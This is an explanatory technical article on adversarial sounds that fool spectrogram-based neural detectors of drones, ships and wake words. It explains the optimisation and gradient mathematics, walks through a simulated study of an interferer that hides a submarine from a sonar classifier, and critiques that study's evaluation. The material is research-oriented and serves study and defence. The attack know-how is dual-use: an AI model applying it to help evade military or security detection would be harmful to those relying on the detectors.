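# Adversarial sounds against spectrogram-based detectors, and the limits set by real speakers

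## How a neural network detects a sound, and what an adversarial sound is

A neural sound detector is a program that reports whether a recording contains a particular sound, such as a bird's call, breaking glass, a ship's engine or a drone. Most detectors first turn the recording into a spectrogram, an image with time along one axis and frequency along the other. A neural network, often of a type first developed for photographs, then scores that image. An adversarial perturbation is a small signal, found by optimisation, that makes a model decide wrongly when added to its input. When the input is audio, the perturbation is itself a sound, and in principle a loudspeaker can play it.

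### One second of audio, step by step

The drone detector of Reuter, Ohlenbusch and Rollwage (2026), in *Improving acoustic drone detection generalization through pretraining and data augmentation*, is small and conventional, which makes it a good one to follow. It works on one second of audio at a time. The microphone delivers that second as a waveform of 16,000 numbers, or samples, each recording the air pressure at one instant. The program first rescales the samples to a standard average power, so a nearby drone and a distant one enter at the same overall level. (A loud added sound therefore shrinks the drone's own share of the input.)

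Next the program cuts the waveform into windows of 25 milliseconds, or 400 samples, and starts a new window every 10 milliseconds. Each window fades in and out, because an abrupt cut would smear energy across frequencies that the sound does not contain. The overlap makes up for the fading: samples at the faint edge of one window lie nearer the middle of another. A Fourier transform then measures how much of each frequency every window contains. The whole procedure is the short-time Fourier transform, or STFT:

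STFT(f, t) = Σₙ w(n) · x(n + tH) · e^(−2πi·f·n/N)

Here x is the waveform, w the fade, N = 400 the length of the window and H = 160 the step to the next one. The index f counts frequencies in steps of 16,000/400 = 40 Hz, and t counts windows. Each result is a complex number. Its magnitude gives the strength of that frequency in that window, and its angle gives the phase, the point the wave has reached in its cycle. The detector discards the phase, squares the magnitude to get power, and takes a logarithm:

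log spectrogram = 10 log₁₀ |STFT|²

Values in a log spectrogram are measured in decibels (dB). If a tone's amplitude rises from 1 to 10, its power rises from 1 to 100 and its value in the spectrogram rises from 0 to 20 dB. Multiplying the amplitude by 10 always adds 20 dB, and doubling it adds about 6 dB, however loud the tone was to begin with. A weak added signal can therefore change the quiet parts of the spectrogram substantially while barely changing the loud ones. For example, adding a tone of amplitude 1, in phase, to a cell that holds amplitude 1 raises the cell by about 6 dB, but adding it to a cell that holds amplitude 100 raises the cell by less than 0.1 dB.

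Reuter and colleagues, like most builders of detectors, insert one more step before the logarithm. They merge neighbouring frequencies into 80 mel bands, each a weighted sum of power over a small range. The mel scale follows human pitch perception, and McLoughlin, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Spectrogram features for audio and speech analysis*, give the usual conversion from a frequency in hertz:

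mel = 2595 log₁₀(1 + frequency/700)

The bands are narrow at low frequencies and wide at high ones. By this formula, half of the rows in an image that spans 0 to 8 kHz lie below about 1.8 kHz. The resulting image has 80 rows and 100 columns.

A spectrogram resembles a photograph only in some ways. McLoughlin and colleagues point out that a cat moved to another corner of a picture is still a cat, whereas a shape moved up the frequency axis is a different sound. Also, one object in a photograph hides another, but two sounds add as complex numbers before the squaring, so they can reinforce or partly cancel each other depending on their phases. The spectrogram therefore depends on the phases even though it doesn't show them.

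An 18-layer convolutional network reduces the 80 × 100 image to a single number z, called the score or logit. The sigmoid function turns this score into a probability, p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), so a score of 0 becomes 0.5, 3 becomes 0.95 and −3 becomes 0.05. The detector reports a drone if p reaches a threshold.

The builder can set that threshold at a value other than 0.5. Reuter and colleagues ran their network on drone-free background recordings and chose the value that only 1% of the one-second segments exceeded, which still comes to about 36 false detections an hour. At this setting, their pretrained networks caught about 99% of segments with a drone within 50 metres, but only 52% to 58% at 100 to 150 metres. Lowering the threshold would catch more drones but raise more false alarms. *Multichannel Keyword Spotting for Noisy Conditions* (2025), which studies detectors of spoken commands, fixed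 the false alarm rate at one in ten hours and compared systems by how many real commands they missed.

The threshold matters just as much to an attacker, because an adversarial sound only has to move z across it, not make the network certain. For a distant drone, z probably starts much closer to the threshold than it does for a drone overhead.

### Where such detectors are in use

Wildlife research relies heavily on mel spectrograms. *Efficient Passive Acoustic Monitoring of Killer Whales* (2026) describes how BirdNET, a widely used program for recognising birds, applies image-classification networks to them. Google DeepMind's counterpart, presented in *Perch 2.0* (van Merriënboer, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2025), converts five seconds of audio into an image of 128 mel bands by 500 time steps, covering 60 Hz to 16 kHz. Its builders removed all bat recordings from the training data because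 a spectrogram with those settings cannot represent bat calls. McLoughlin and colleagues note that researchers still use plain spectrograms with evenly spaced frequencies for bats, since a scale modelled on human hearing makes little sense for ultrasound.

Log-mel spectrograms also dominate in security surveillance and factory machine monitoring. For ships at sea, *From Signals to Evidence* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) separates detecting that a vessel is present from recognizing what kind it is. Networks that work on time-frequency images have improved both. But they typically output only a label and perhaps a confidence score, without explaining the acoustic evidence behind the label, so an operator has little to check a wrong answer against.

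Drones have brought acoustic detection back to the battlefield. Ukraine's Sky Fortress network uses many cheap microphones to detect drones that fly too low for radar, and Lithuania's defence ministry announced a pilot of the system in October 2026, according to Zhang Xin (2026) in *在战场需求的强力牵引之下，声学探测网络技术“重获新生”*, an article in the Chinese military's newspaper. Civilian versions are also available. One company's microphones cost €100 to €150 each, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *A Czech AI startup says it can detect drones by sound*.

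The most familiar detectors listen for wake words. *End-to-End Efficiency in Keyword Spotting* (2025) explains that Alexa, Google Assistant and Siri each run a small network on the device and contact the cloud only after it detects the wake word. Wake-word systems use either log-mel spectrograms or mel-frequency cepstral coefficients, which compress the spectrogram further.

### The attacker's problem

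Training a detector means adjusting the network's internal weights until a quantity called the loss is small. The loss measures how far the output lies from the right answer. An attacker leaves the weights alone and adjusts the input until the loss is large. Write x for the recording, δ for the perturbation, S for the step from waveform to log spectrogram, D for the network, ℓ for the loss, and y for the truth, which is 1 if the sound is present and 0 if it is absent. The problem is then

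maximise ℓ(D(S(x + δ)), y) over all δ in C

where C is the constraint set: the perturbations that the attacker can produce and is willing to use. Bassett, Van Dellen and Austin (2024), in *Adversarial Perturbations of Physical Signals*, pose a problem of this form for a simulated underwater detector, with the physics of the water among the constraints. The usual way to solve it is to compute the gradient, the direction in which a tiny change to δ raises the loss fastest, which means differentiating through the spectrogram as well as the network.

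Without C the problem would be trivial, because anyone can defeat a microphone by drowning it out. The simplest constraint caps the size of every sample of δ. Researchers mostly report how quiet the perturbation is using the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), 10 log₁₀(Σx²/Σδ²), which compares the original's power with the perturbation's. At 20 dB the perturbation has a tenth of the original's amplitude. In *Mirage Fools the Ear, Mute Hides the Truth*, Su, Jin and colleagues (2025) attacked two networks that mark when each of several sounds starts and stops. They changed one network's output in 82% of the time frames they targeted at an SNR of 20 dB, and the other's in 92% at 13.6 dB.

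Those ratios make the attack look somewhat better than it is. Su and colleagues perturbed only the three-second stretch they wanted to alter, but their formula averages over the whole clip. In a 25-second clip of steady loudness, that alone adds about 9 dB to the ratio.

How well the attacker can solve the problem depends on what they know. In a white-box attack they have the network and its gradients, while in a black-box attack they can at most send it inputs and see its outputs. *A Survey of Threats Against Voice Authentication and Anti-Spoofing Systems* (2025) describes white-box results as the upper limit of what an attack can do, because working products rarely expose their internals.

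An attacker who knows only part of a system can still fool it, but succeeds less often the more they have to guess about the model. In *Concept-Based Adversarial Audio*, Torp, Niyigaba and Breuer (2026) computed perturbations against public audio encoders from the CLAP family, which many other systems reuse as a component, and then tested the perturbations on systems they had never queried. On a standard set of environmental sounds, the perturbations reversed 71% of correct decisions in a system that contained one of those encoders unchanged, 50% in a system whose builders had trained such an encoder further, and 18% in a system whose encoder other researchers had trained independently.

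### Changing the spectrogram, changing the file, playing a sound

Attackers differ in what they can alter as well as in what they know about the network. Bassett and colleagues distinguish logical access, the ability to alter the detector's input directly, from physical access, the ability to alter only the surroundings of its sensor. For sound, it helps to divide logical access further, because an attacker might alter either the spectrogram or the audio file it was computed from.

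An attacker who can rewrite the spectrogram inside the software may set every pixel to any value, as with a photograph, but most of the possible images are not the spectrogram of any sound. A plain spectrogram of the one-second clip described above holds 201 frequencies by 100 windows, or 20,100 values, all computed from only 16,000 samples. Each sample also falls into two or three overlapping windows, so changing the sound to brighten one pixel changes neighbouring pixels too.

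That arithmetic limits an attacker who changes the audio file, but the attacker controls the waveform exactly. They can set each sample separately, align the perturbation with the original to 1/16,000 of a second, and subtract from the original as easily as add to it. Anyone who uploads a clip to a moderation system is in this position.

An attacker who plays a sound near the microphone loses most of that control. The speaker can produce only certain signals, its emittable set, which depends on its frequency range, maximum output and distortion. Between speaker and microphone, the sound weakens, echoes off surfaces and mixes with other sounds. *Over-the-Air Adversarial Attack Detection* (2025) observes that perturbations are especially vulnerable to these effects because they are small by design. The attacker must also align the perturbation in time with a sound they do not control. In the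 survey of threats to voice authentication, one white-box attack on speaker verification succeeded 98% of the time as a file and 50% of the time over the air (played by a speaker and recorded by a microphone).

The losses follow from the form of the problem. Someone editing the file could make any change that a played sound makes to a recording, and someone drawing on the spectrogram could make any change that an edit to the file produces there. The reverse is not true in either case. The constraint set C therefore shrinks with each step from spectrogram to file to played sound, so the maximum cannot increase if the loudness limit stays the same. In practice an attacker with a speaker may simply turn it up, so a success rate for played sound means little without the playback level.

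### Hiding a real sound and causing a false alarm

A present-or-absent detector can be wrong in two ways, and an attacker may want either. In a hiding attack, the sound is present (y = 1) and the perturbation lowers the score below the threshold. In a false-alarm attack, the sound is absent (y = 0) and the perturbation raises the score above the threshold. Su and colleagues call these attacks Mute and Mirage, and Torp and colleagues call them bypass and trigger.

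With a speaker in the open air, hiding a drone is much harder than causing a false alarm. To hide a drone, the added sound has to reach the microphone together with the drone's own noise and keep working for as long as the drone is in range. If it succeeded in 90% of one-second segments, and the segments were independent, the chance of it succeeding in every segment of a 30-second flight would be about 4%. A sound meant to cause a false alarm needs to succeed in only one segment. Real systems typically merge detections over time before alerting anyone, as Reuter and colleagues note, and this reduces the difference in difficulty.

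False alarms can also occur without any optimisation. A recording of the target sound is often enough. In *Bird-Call Recognition Across Distance* (2026), BirdNET identified 19 or 20 of 20 bird calls played from a speaker at every tested distance up to 24 feet. Ordinary noises can also trigger a detector by accident. The most heavily augmented version of Reuter and colleagues' drone detector was triggered by about 17% of washing-machine segments and 16% of chainsaw segments. An adversarial false alarm is interesting only if a human listener would not mistake the sound for the target, so an experiment that doesn't compare the detector with human listeners shows little.

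### From pictures to loudspeakers

The methods came from image recognition, where Szegedy and colleagues described adversarial perturbations in 2014 and others soon found fast ways to compute them. According to Su and colleagues, Carlini and Wagner applied the idea to speech recognition in 2018 by optimising audio files against a network they knew fully, and Yakura and Sakuma worked in the same year on versions meant to work when played aloud. However, the table of audio attacks in *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) includes a black-box attack on speech recognisers that used played sound as early as 2015. In 2019 Subramanian and colleagues applied existing methods, several of them devised for images, to classifiers of everyday sounds. For years, work on played sound concentrated on voices, and detectors of drones, ships and gunshots got much less attention. Bassett and colleagues took up that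 setting in 2024, using a simulated ocean. Su and colleagues attacked general sound detectors in 2025, but only with audio files, not played sound. In November 2026 Torp and colleagues played their sounds through a small studio speaker on a noisy Hollywood street, recorded them with an iPhone, and still changed some of the decisions.

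## A complete example: a simulated underwater detector

The underwater study by Bassett and colleagues, which appeared in February 2024, includes every part of the attacker's problem: a source, a speaker, the water between them and the detector, a spectrogram and a network. The three researchers work at the US Naval Postgraduate School, and the Office of Naval Research funded them. In their scenario, a submarine tries to cross an area monitored by an underwater microphone. A separate device near the submarine, the interferer, plays a sound meant to make the detector report no submarine while hardly changing its spectrogram.

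### The optimisation problem

Call the submarine's sound g(t) and the interferer's sound f(t). Each enters the water at one point and spreads as a pressure wave. The pressure u at position x and time t follows the wave equation:

∂²u/∂t² = c²∇²u + f(t) · b(x − xᵢ) + g(t) · b(x − xₛ)

Here c is the speed of sound, xᵢ and xₛ are the positions of the interferer and the submarine, and b is a narrow bump that concentrates each sound at its own position. The term ∇²u measures how the pressure at a point differs from the average just around it. Where the pressure is below that average, it accelerates upward, and this is how a disturbance passes through the water.

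The equation is linear, so the two sounds simply add. The interferer cannot muffle or alter the submarine's sound. It can only contribute a second sound, which arrives at the detector's position x_d on top of the first:

s(t) = u(x_d, t) + background noise

The detector computes the log spectrogram S(s), and the network D turns it into a probability p that the submarine is present. The attacker's problem is then

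maximise ℓ(D(S(s)), y) over all f whose STFT is zero outside the allowed band

The loss ℓ is binary cross-entropy, which equals −log p if the submarine is present (y = 1) and −log(1 − p) if it is absent (y = 0). The loss is large when the network is confidently wrong. Bassett and colleagues also used this loss to train their networks.

The allowed band, 100 to 6,000 Hz, stands in for a real speaker. The problem omits a speaker's other limits, its maximum output and its distortion. It also sets no cap on the loudness of f, which matters a good deal for interpreting the results.

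### The water, the tones and the networks

The simulation is two-dimensional and covers a square of open water, 100 metres on a side, far from the surface and the seabed. The edges of the square absorb nearly all the sound that reaches them, so there are almost no echoes. Sound travels at 1,525 metres per second. The simulation covers one second in 6,000 steps, starting from silence.

Nothing moves during that second. In metres, the submarine is at (5, 75), the interferer at (9.75, 68.75) and the detector at (52.5, 12.5). The interferer is exactly on the line from the submarine to the detector, a tenth of the way along. It is 70.7 metres from the detector and the submarine is 78.5 metres away, so the interferer's sound takes about 5 milliseconds less to reach the detector.

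Bassett and colleagues replaced the complicated noise of a real submarine with a pure tone. They used 80 tones, from 10 to 800 Hz in steps of 10 Hz, all equally loud at the source. They labelled the tones up to 400 Hz "malicious", meaning the submarine, and those above 400 Hz "benign". For each tone, they computed what the detector would receive and added random noise. They used 40 draws of noise per tone to produce 3,200 spectrograms for training. They used another 800, ten per tone, to decide when to stop training, and a final 800 as the validation cases for the attack.

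Each spectrogram has 129 frequency rows, from 0 to 3,000 Hz, and 94 time columns. Inception V3, GoogLeNet and VGG-19 scored the spectrograms. All three networks were originally trained to sort photographs into 1,000 categories, and Bassett and colleagues replaced and retrained only the final layers. Reusing most of a trained network this way is still common for ship noise, according to *Linear probing enables Ship-Radiated Noise recognition with pretrained audio embeddings* (2026), although that paper starts from networks trained on sound.

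### The attack and its results

Bassett and colleagues computed a separate interfering signal for every validation spectrogram that a network had classified correctly. Each optimisation started from silence and used L-BFGS, a standard method that uses the gradients from its last few steps to estimate how the loss curves, which gives better steps than the current gradient alone. A projection kept each step within the allowed band. The optimisation ran for at most 100 iterations, with a check after every tenth, and stopped early if the network's classification had changed.

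The results were as follows:

| Network | Correct without the interferer (of 800) | Accuracy without it | Accuracy with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception V3 | 782 | 97.75% | 0% |
| GoogLeNet | 780 | 97.50% | 0% |
| VGG-19 | 767 | 95.88% | 0.125% |

The 0.125% is a single spectrogram, the only one of more than 2,300 on which the attack failed. The optimisations took only a few hours in total because Bassett and colleagues worked out the effect of the water once, in advance.

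The paper describes two cases in detail. In the first, the submarine emits a 260 Hz tone, and Inception V3 classifies the spectrogram as malicious with 99.0% confidence. With the interferer switched on, that confidence drops to 0.01%. The interferer's amplitude is about 0.1, compared with 1 for the submarine's tone, which makes it about 10 times weaker, or 20 dB. In the second case, the tone is at 70 Hz, and GoogLeNet's confidence drops from 95.7% to 0.01%. This interferer is nearly 20 times weaker than the tone, or about 26 dB. The 70 Hz spectrograms with and without the interferer look very similar, but the paper points out a difference at 0.4 seconds and 1,150 Hz.

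These sounds leave the submarine's tone almost untouched in the spectrogram and change the network's answer through small additions elsewhere. A signal with a tenth of the tone's amplitude could cancel only about a tenth of it, which would lower its level by about 1 dB. The interferer could barely do even that, because the tone is at 70 Hz, below the allowed band.

Both sounds are probably also louder than they needed to be. To reverse the first decision, the attack had to lower the score from 4.6 (a probability of 99%) to just below 0, but it lowered the score to about −9.2, three times as far. The second attack moved the score about four times as far as necessary. The program checked for success only every tenth iteration, so the score could move well past the threshold before the attack stopped.

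### What a success rate near 100% means here

An attacker with no loudness limit should succeed nearly always, if only by drowning out the submarine, so the striking numbers in the table are less informative than how loud the interferer had to be. The paper reports little about this. It gives the two examples, and says that "many" of the interfering signals were much weaker than the submarine's and that many looked no different from the background noise. It doesn't give an average, a range or the loudest case, so readers can't tell whether a typical interferer was 20 dB or 6 dB below the source, or whether one of the three networks was harder to fool than the others.

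The table also combines two attacks. Half of the tones are benign, and for those the interferer was trying to cause a false alarm, which would not help a submarine pass unnoticed. Inception V3 and GoogLeNet had an accuracy of 0%, so both attacks always worked against them. But hiding a low tone might take a louder or quieter sound than making a high tone look malicious, and the paper does not report loudness separately for the two attacks.

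A comparison with random noise is missing too. To show that the optimisation matters, an experimenter would play ordinary noise with the same energy and allowed band, and count how many decisions it reversed. *Attack-Dependent Robustness of Neural Audio Codecs for Adversarial ASR* (2026), a study of speech recognition, includes a control of this kind. On recordings with a peak amplitude of 1, one recogniser's error rate was 5.3% with random noise of at most 0.0001 and 6.1% with random noise 200 times larger. With an optimised perturbation of at most 0.0001, the error rate was 6.8%, higher than with the larger random noise.

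There is some indirect evidence that the underwater result would pass such a test. Every validation spectrogram already contained random noise, and the networks still classified more than 95% of them correctly. But that noise resembled the noise in the training data, and most of it lay close to the tone. No training example contained much energy far above 800 Hz, so even a faint hiss there would be new to the networks. The logarithm would also make it prominent, because those cells are otherwise almost silent. Unoptimised hiss could quite possibly reverse some of the decisions too. The 1,150 Hz difference in the second example suggests that the attack made at least some use of this region.

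Bassett and colleagues also did not run the attack without the band limit, so their experiment shows that an attack can succeed within the band but not how much the limit hinders it. The effect may be small, since the limit removes little besides the frequencies below 100 Hz.

### What the attacker knew

The attacker has white-box access to the network and exact knowledge of the tone, the positions and how the water carries sound between them. Some of this is plausible, since a submarine's crew might know their own vessel's noise well and could place the interferer where they liked.

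It is much less plausible that an attacker would know the noise. Each interfering signal was optimised against one particular spectrogram, including its random noise. At sea, the attacker would have to play the sound before or while that noise reached the detector, so they could not have used the noise to calculate the signal.

Bassett and colleagues could have measured how much this matters with a simple check: add each finished signal to the same tone with a fresh draw of noise, and count how often the network is still wrong. They do not report doing so. Some of the signals might well have still worked, since a score of −9.2 leaves a wide margin for changes in the noise. They suggest that future work look for universal perturbations that would succeed whatever the background noise.

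The interferer's position probably matters little with a single microphone in open water. Being 7.9 metres closer than the submarine makes its sound only about 0.5 dB stronger at the detector in two dimensions, and would make it about 0.9 dB stronger in three. Moving the interferer mainly changes the delay and level of its sound, and an attacker who knows the geometry can correct for both. Position would matter more against a detector with several microphones, which could estimate the direction of each sound. An interferer would then stand out unless it was on the line. The study tests only one interferer position and a single-microphone detector.

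A RAND report on adversarial attacks in military settings notes that Gilmer and colleagues reviewed the field in 2018 and found many of its threat models unrealistic or contrived. The motive in the submarine scenario is fairly realistic, because a navy has obvious reasons to hide a submarine and the means to build an interferer, but the knowledge the attacker needs is contrived.

### Tones in place of ships

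Every spectrogram in this study contains a tone, and "absent" means a tone above 400 Hz. The networks therefore learned to tell low tones from high ones, and never had to decide whether the water was empty. Hiding the submarine meant getting them to classify a low tone as a high one. An attack on a detector that had learned what empty water sounds like might be easier or harder.

The boundary between the classes is also artificial. Each column of the spectrogram covers 64 samples, or about 11 milliseconds, which is too short to separate frequencies less than about 94 Hz apart. Tones just either side of the boundary, such as 400 and 410 Hz, therefore produce nearly the same image but have opposite labels. This probably explains many of the 18 to 33 mistakes each network made with no interferer. Tones near the boundary should also be easier to attack, although the two detailed examples, at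 260 and 70 Hz, are well away from it.

Real ships give a network more information to use. *Underwater Acoustic Target Recognition Based on Supervised Feature-Separation Algorithm* (2018) divides a ship's noise into four parts, from the propulsion engines, the propeller, the auxiliary machinery and the flow of water around the hull. The engines and propellers produce series of related low-frequency tones, which are important for recognising the vessel. An interferer would have to outweigh a pattern of tones plus broadband noise, and it's not obvious that a sound 20 dB weaker could do that. But real recordings are also harder to classify, so a network's score may start closer to the threshold.

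The simulated background noise favours the attacker more clearly. Bassett and colleagues wanted the noise to weaken towards higher frequencies, since water absorbs those more, so they made the noise in each frequency row proportional to the strength of the received tone in that row. As a result, the noise is strongest at the submarine's own frequency, fades if the submarine moves away, and leaves the upper part of the spectrogram nearly silent. Real sea noise comes from wind, waves, animals and other ships, and doesn't depend on the submarine. It would fill many of those silent cells, and the interferer would probably have to be louder to change them.

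Conditions at sea also vary from one recording to the next. *Adversarial multi-task underwater acoustic target recognition* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2024) uses ShipsEar, a public collection of ship recordings, and summarizes the place, date, water depth, wind speed and distance to the ship for those recordings. The simulation has one distance and no wind, surface or seabed.

Even the simulated water is only approximate. The program divides the square into 23,270 triangles with sides of about a metre. A sound wave in this water is 1.9 metres long at 800 Hz and 1.3 metres long at 1,150 Hz, so about two mesh points or fewer fall on each cycle, too few to simulate the wave accurately. Bassett and colleagues call the mesh "fairly coarse" and describe the experiments as a proof of concept. The coarse mesh probably doesn't undermine the main result, because the attacker optimises against whatever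 the simulated water does to the sound, even if the simulation is inaccurate. A finer mesh would change the interfering signals, but there is no particular reason to think it would stop them from working.

The study's result is narrower than its scenario suggests, but still useful. An attacker who must emit sound from one point, within a limited band, through a medium that delays and weakens it, can reverse nearly every decision of three different networks, provided the attacker knows everything else. These physical constraints are therefore not enough of a defence on their own. Bassett and colleagues also conclude that neural networks are ill-suited to settings where a motivated adversary can manipulate the input and mistakes are costly. That may be right, but the experiment can't show it for a detector at sea, where the adversary would know much less.

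### Attacks on recordings of real ships

*Adversarial Attacks in Underwater Acoustic Target Recognition with Deep Learning Models* (2023) appeared three months before the simulation and reported attacks on networks trained on recordings of real ships. Feng, Zhu and colleagues cut recordings from ShipsEar and a second public collection, DeepShip, into five-second pieces and trained four networks to recognise the type of ship. Two were convolutional networks, which scan the spectrogram in small patches, and two were transformers, which compare all parts of it with one another. The attack altered the mel spectrogram directly. At the strongest setting, accuracy fell from over 90% to below 25% on ShipsEar, and from about 78% to below 20% on DeepShip.

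Unlike the attack in the simulation, this one had a fixed limit on its strength, so the results show differences between the networks. Feng and colleagues report that, on ShipsEar, the weakest setting of projected gradient descent left the two convolutional networks with 84% and 53% accuracy, and the two transformers with only 23% and 8%. The SNR was similar for all four, at about 22 to 24 dB. At the strongest setting, where the SNR was about 16 to 19 dB, all four were below 20% accuracy. The three networks in the underwater simulation may have differed just as much, but the attack on them continued until it succeeded, which would hide such differences.

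ShipsEar also has a class for background noise, which the simulation lacks. In two examples, the attack made a convolutional network classify a ship as background noise, so the network missed the ship. One was an ocean liner, and the other was from the class of fishing boats, tugs and dredgers.

However, Feng and colleagues changed only the values of an image. They did not check whether any waveform would produce the altered image, or whether a speaker could play that waveform through water. They conclude that listeners would not notice the perturbations, but they base this on the SNR and on how similar the spectrograms look, not on a listening test.

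The 2024 review *Sonar-based Deep Learning in Underwater Robotics* lists attacks from 2020 and 2021, but these target imaging sonar, which sends out pulses and builds a picture from the echoes instead of listening for a vessel's own noise. Nobody seems to have repeated Bassett and colleagues' simulation with recordings of real ships, or played an interfering signal of this kind in real water.

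## Computing the perturbation through a log spectrogram

An attacker has two ways to fool a network that scores spectrograms. In the image route, the attacker changes the spectrogram's pixels until the network gives the wrong answer, then builds a waveform to match. In the waveform route, the attacker adjusts the sound itself by calculating how a small change in each sample would affect the loss after passing through the STFT, the decibel scale and the network. The attack on recordings of real ships used the image route but did not go on to build a waveform, while the simulated interferer used the waveform route.

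Researchers still perturb the spectrogram image directly, partly because it is quicker. *Adaptive Compression and Targeted Perturbation* (2026), a paper on detecting synthetic speech, describes a detector trained on log-mel images with perturbed pixels. An earlier method altered the STFT and rebuilt the waveform. Skipping the rebuilding saves computation, but it is harmless only if some sound would produce the altered image, and often none would.

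### From the loss back to the samples

X(f, t) is the STFT of the altered recording x + δ. The log spectrogram gives the level of each cell in decibels, L(f, t) = 10 log₁₀ |X(f, t)|² = 20 log₁₀ |X(f, t)|. The calculation works backwards from the loss.

Backpropagation, the same procedure that trains networks, gives the effect of each pixel on the loss:

g(f, t) = ∂ℓ/∂L(f, t)

If g is positive, brightening that cell helps the attacker. If it is negative, darkening the cell helps. The next step converts decibels to magnitude:

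∂L/∂|X| = 20/(ln 10 · |X|) ≈ 8.69/|X|

The magnitude depends on the real part a and the imaginary part b of X, since |X| = √(a² + b²). Its derivatives are a/|X| and b/|X|. Multiplying everything so far and storing the two results as one complex number gives

G(f, t) = g(f, t) · (8.69/|X|) · (X/|X|)

The last factor has length 1 and carries the phase of the cell. To get from the cells of window t to its samples, the attacker's program applies an inverse Fourier transform and then the fade w:

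r(n, t) = w(n) · Σ_f Re[G(f, t) · e^(2πi·f·n/N)]

Finally, the program adds up the contributions from every window that contains a given sample m:

∂ℓ/∂δ(m) = Σ_t r(m − tH, t)

With the drone detector's windows, this sum has two or three terms. *Neural source-filter-based waveform model for statistical parametric speech synthesis* (2018) derives the steps from log spectrum to waveform in full, and *STFT spectral loss for training a neural speech waveform model* (2018) gives a shorter version. Both papers use the derivatives to train speech generators rather than for attacks, and both note that the fast Fourier transform makes the calculation efficient. Current software differentiates through the whole chain automatically.

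The gradient is a sum of short tones, one for each spectrogram cell, or about 20,000 for one second of audio. Each tone has its cell's frequency and an amplitude proportional to |g|/|X|. It is in phase with the sound already there if g is positive and in opposite phase if g is negative. The attacker needs the phase, which the detector discards, to know whether to raise or lower each sample.

The update rule that Su and colleagues give for their attack on sound event detectors uses only the sign of this gradient, so each update moves every sample by the same amount, up or down. They capped the size of each sample of the perturbation at 0.02 for one network and 0.05 for the other.

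### What the logarithm does

Because the slope is 8.69/|X|, a faint added sound changes quiet cells much more than loud ones. If the network is equally sensitive to the decibel values of two cells with amplitudes 0.01 and 1, the gradient with respect to amplitude is 100 times larger for the quiet cell. A plain gradient step therefore adds 100 times the amplitude, and 10,000 times the energy, to that cell. The slope is only reliable for small steps. At an amplitude of 0.01, it predicts that adding 0.01 will raise the level by 8.7 dB, but the true rise is 6 dB because the slope halves as the amplitude doubles. This is one reason to take many small steps and recompute the gradient after each.

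In a silent cell the slope would be infinite, so programmers add a small constant ε inside the logarithm. With 20 log₁₀(|X| + ε), the slope is 8.69/(|X| + ε), which is at most 8.69/ε. *SAME* (2026), which describes a network for compressing music, explains the trade-off in choosing ε. The function is roughly linear for magnitudes well below ε and logarithmic for magnitudes well above it. A tiny value such as 10⁻⁸ still allows enormous gradients in quiet cells, many of which hold only leakage, the energy that the window spreads from louder frequencies nearby. A value of 1 suppresses the leakage, but it puts the transition from linear to logarithmic at a level unrelated to the loudness of the recording. *SAME* instead scales the transition to the signal.

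Many programs add the constant to the power rather than the magnitude, giving 10 log₁₀(|X|² + ε). The slope with respect to |X| is then 8.69|X|/(|X|² + ε), which peaks at |X| = √ε and falls to zero at |X| = 0. An attacker who starts from digital silence therefore gets no gradient, even though a faint sound would change the pixel a great deal. Starting from faint random noise avoids the problem, and a recording from a real microphone already contains some.

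Mel bands remove some of the targets that a small perturbation can change a lot. A band's level depends on the total power of its frequencies, so a quiet frequency that shares a band with a loud one has almost no influence. If a band merges two frequencies with equal weight, one of amplitude 1 and one of amplitude 0.01, doubling the quiet one raises the band's level by about 0.001 dB, whereas it would raise a row containing only that frequency by 6 dB. The bands are widest at high frequencies, so the effect should be strongest there.

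In *Adversarial Attacks in Sound Event Classification* (2019), Subramanian, Benetos and colleagues attacked five published networks that sorted sounds into 41 classes. They used 246 clips, six from each class. Four networks took log-mel spectrograms as input and one took the raw waveform. The attacks altered the audio, so for the log-mel networks the gradient had to pass through the spectrogram computation.

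They also tested white noise, the control that the underwater study lacked. At an SNR of 20 dB, it changed 21% of the labels. A single step along the sign of the gradient changed only 31% at the same SNR. Two iterative attacks, DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner, changed more than 99% with far quieter perturbations. Against the log-mel networks, their average SNR was between 49 and 56 dB, depending on the network and the attack. At 50 dB, the perturbation's amplitude is about 1/300 of the original's.

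It took louder perturbations to fool the raw-waveform network, with average SNRs of 42 and 46 dB. The network closest to it in design, which used log-mel input, was fooled at 55 and 56 dB. Subramanian and colleagues suggest that raw-audio networks might be more robust. The logarithm could explain the difference, since it greatly increases the influence of faint sounds in quiet regions, but one pair of networks isn't enough to establish that. The two attacks also distributed their noise differently. In a recording of a glockenspiel, the Carlini and Wagner attack added noise to the silence at the end, while DeepFool put little there and spread its noise across the spectrum.

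### Filling quiet cells and cancelling loud ones

A gradient can ask for a cell to become darker as easily as brighter. An attacker who can only add sound has to darken it by cancellation, with a wave that opposes the one already there. To lower a cell of amplitude 1 by 20 dB, to 0.1, the opposing wave needs an amplitude of at least 0.9. The table compares this with other changes of 20 dB:

| Starting amplitude | Change | Least amplitude to add | Phase required |
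|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | up 20 dB | 0.09 | in phase, or any phase with 0.11 |
| 0.01 | down 20 dB | 0.009 | within 5.7° of opposite |
| 1 | up 20 dB | 9 | in phase, or any phase with 11 |
| 1 | down 20 dB | 0.9 | within 5.7° of opposite |

Darkening a cell by 20 dB takes a tenth of the perturbation amplitude needed to brighten it by 20 dB. But the cells an attacker would most like to darken hold the target sound, and those are usually loud. Brightening a quiet cell of amplitude 0.01 by 20 dB takes a tenth of the perturbation amplitude, and a hundredth of the energy, needed to darken a cell of amplitude 1 by 20 dB.

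Cancelling a cell, unlike filling a quiet one, also depends on precise timing. Lowering the cell by the full 20 dB requires a phase error of no more than 5.7°, whatever the amplitude of the added wave. At 1,000 Hz, that is 16 microseconds, or about half a centimetre of travel through air. If the phase is random, an added wave of amplitude 0.9 lowers a cell of amplitude 1 only about 35% of the time, and it raises the average power by 2.6 dB.

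A hiding attack will therefore tend to leave the target sound in place and fill quiet cells with patterns that lower the network's score for the target. The simulated interferer seems to have worked this way. How well this works depends on the network. If a detector used only the target's own loud cells, the attacker would have to cancel the target sound to hide it.

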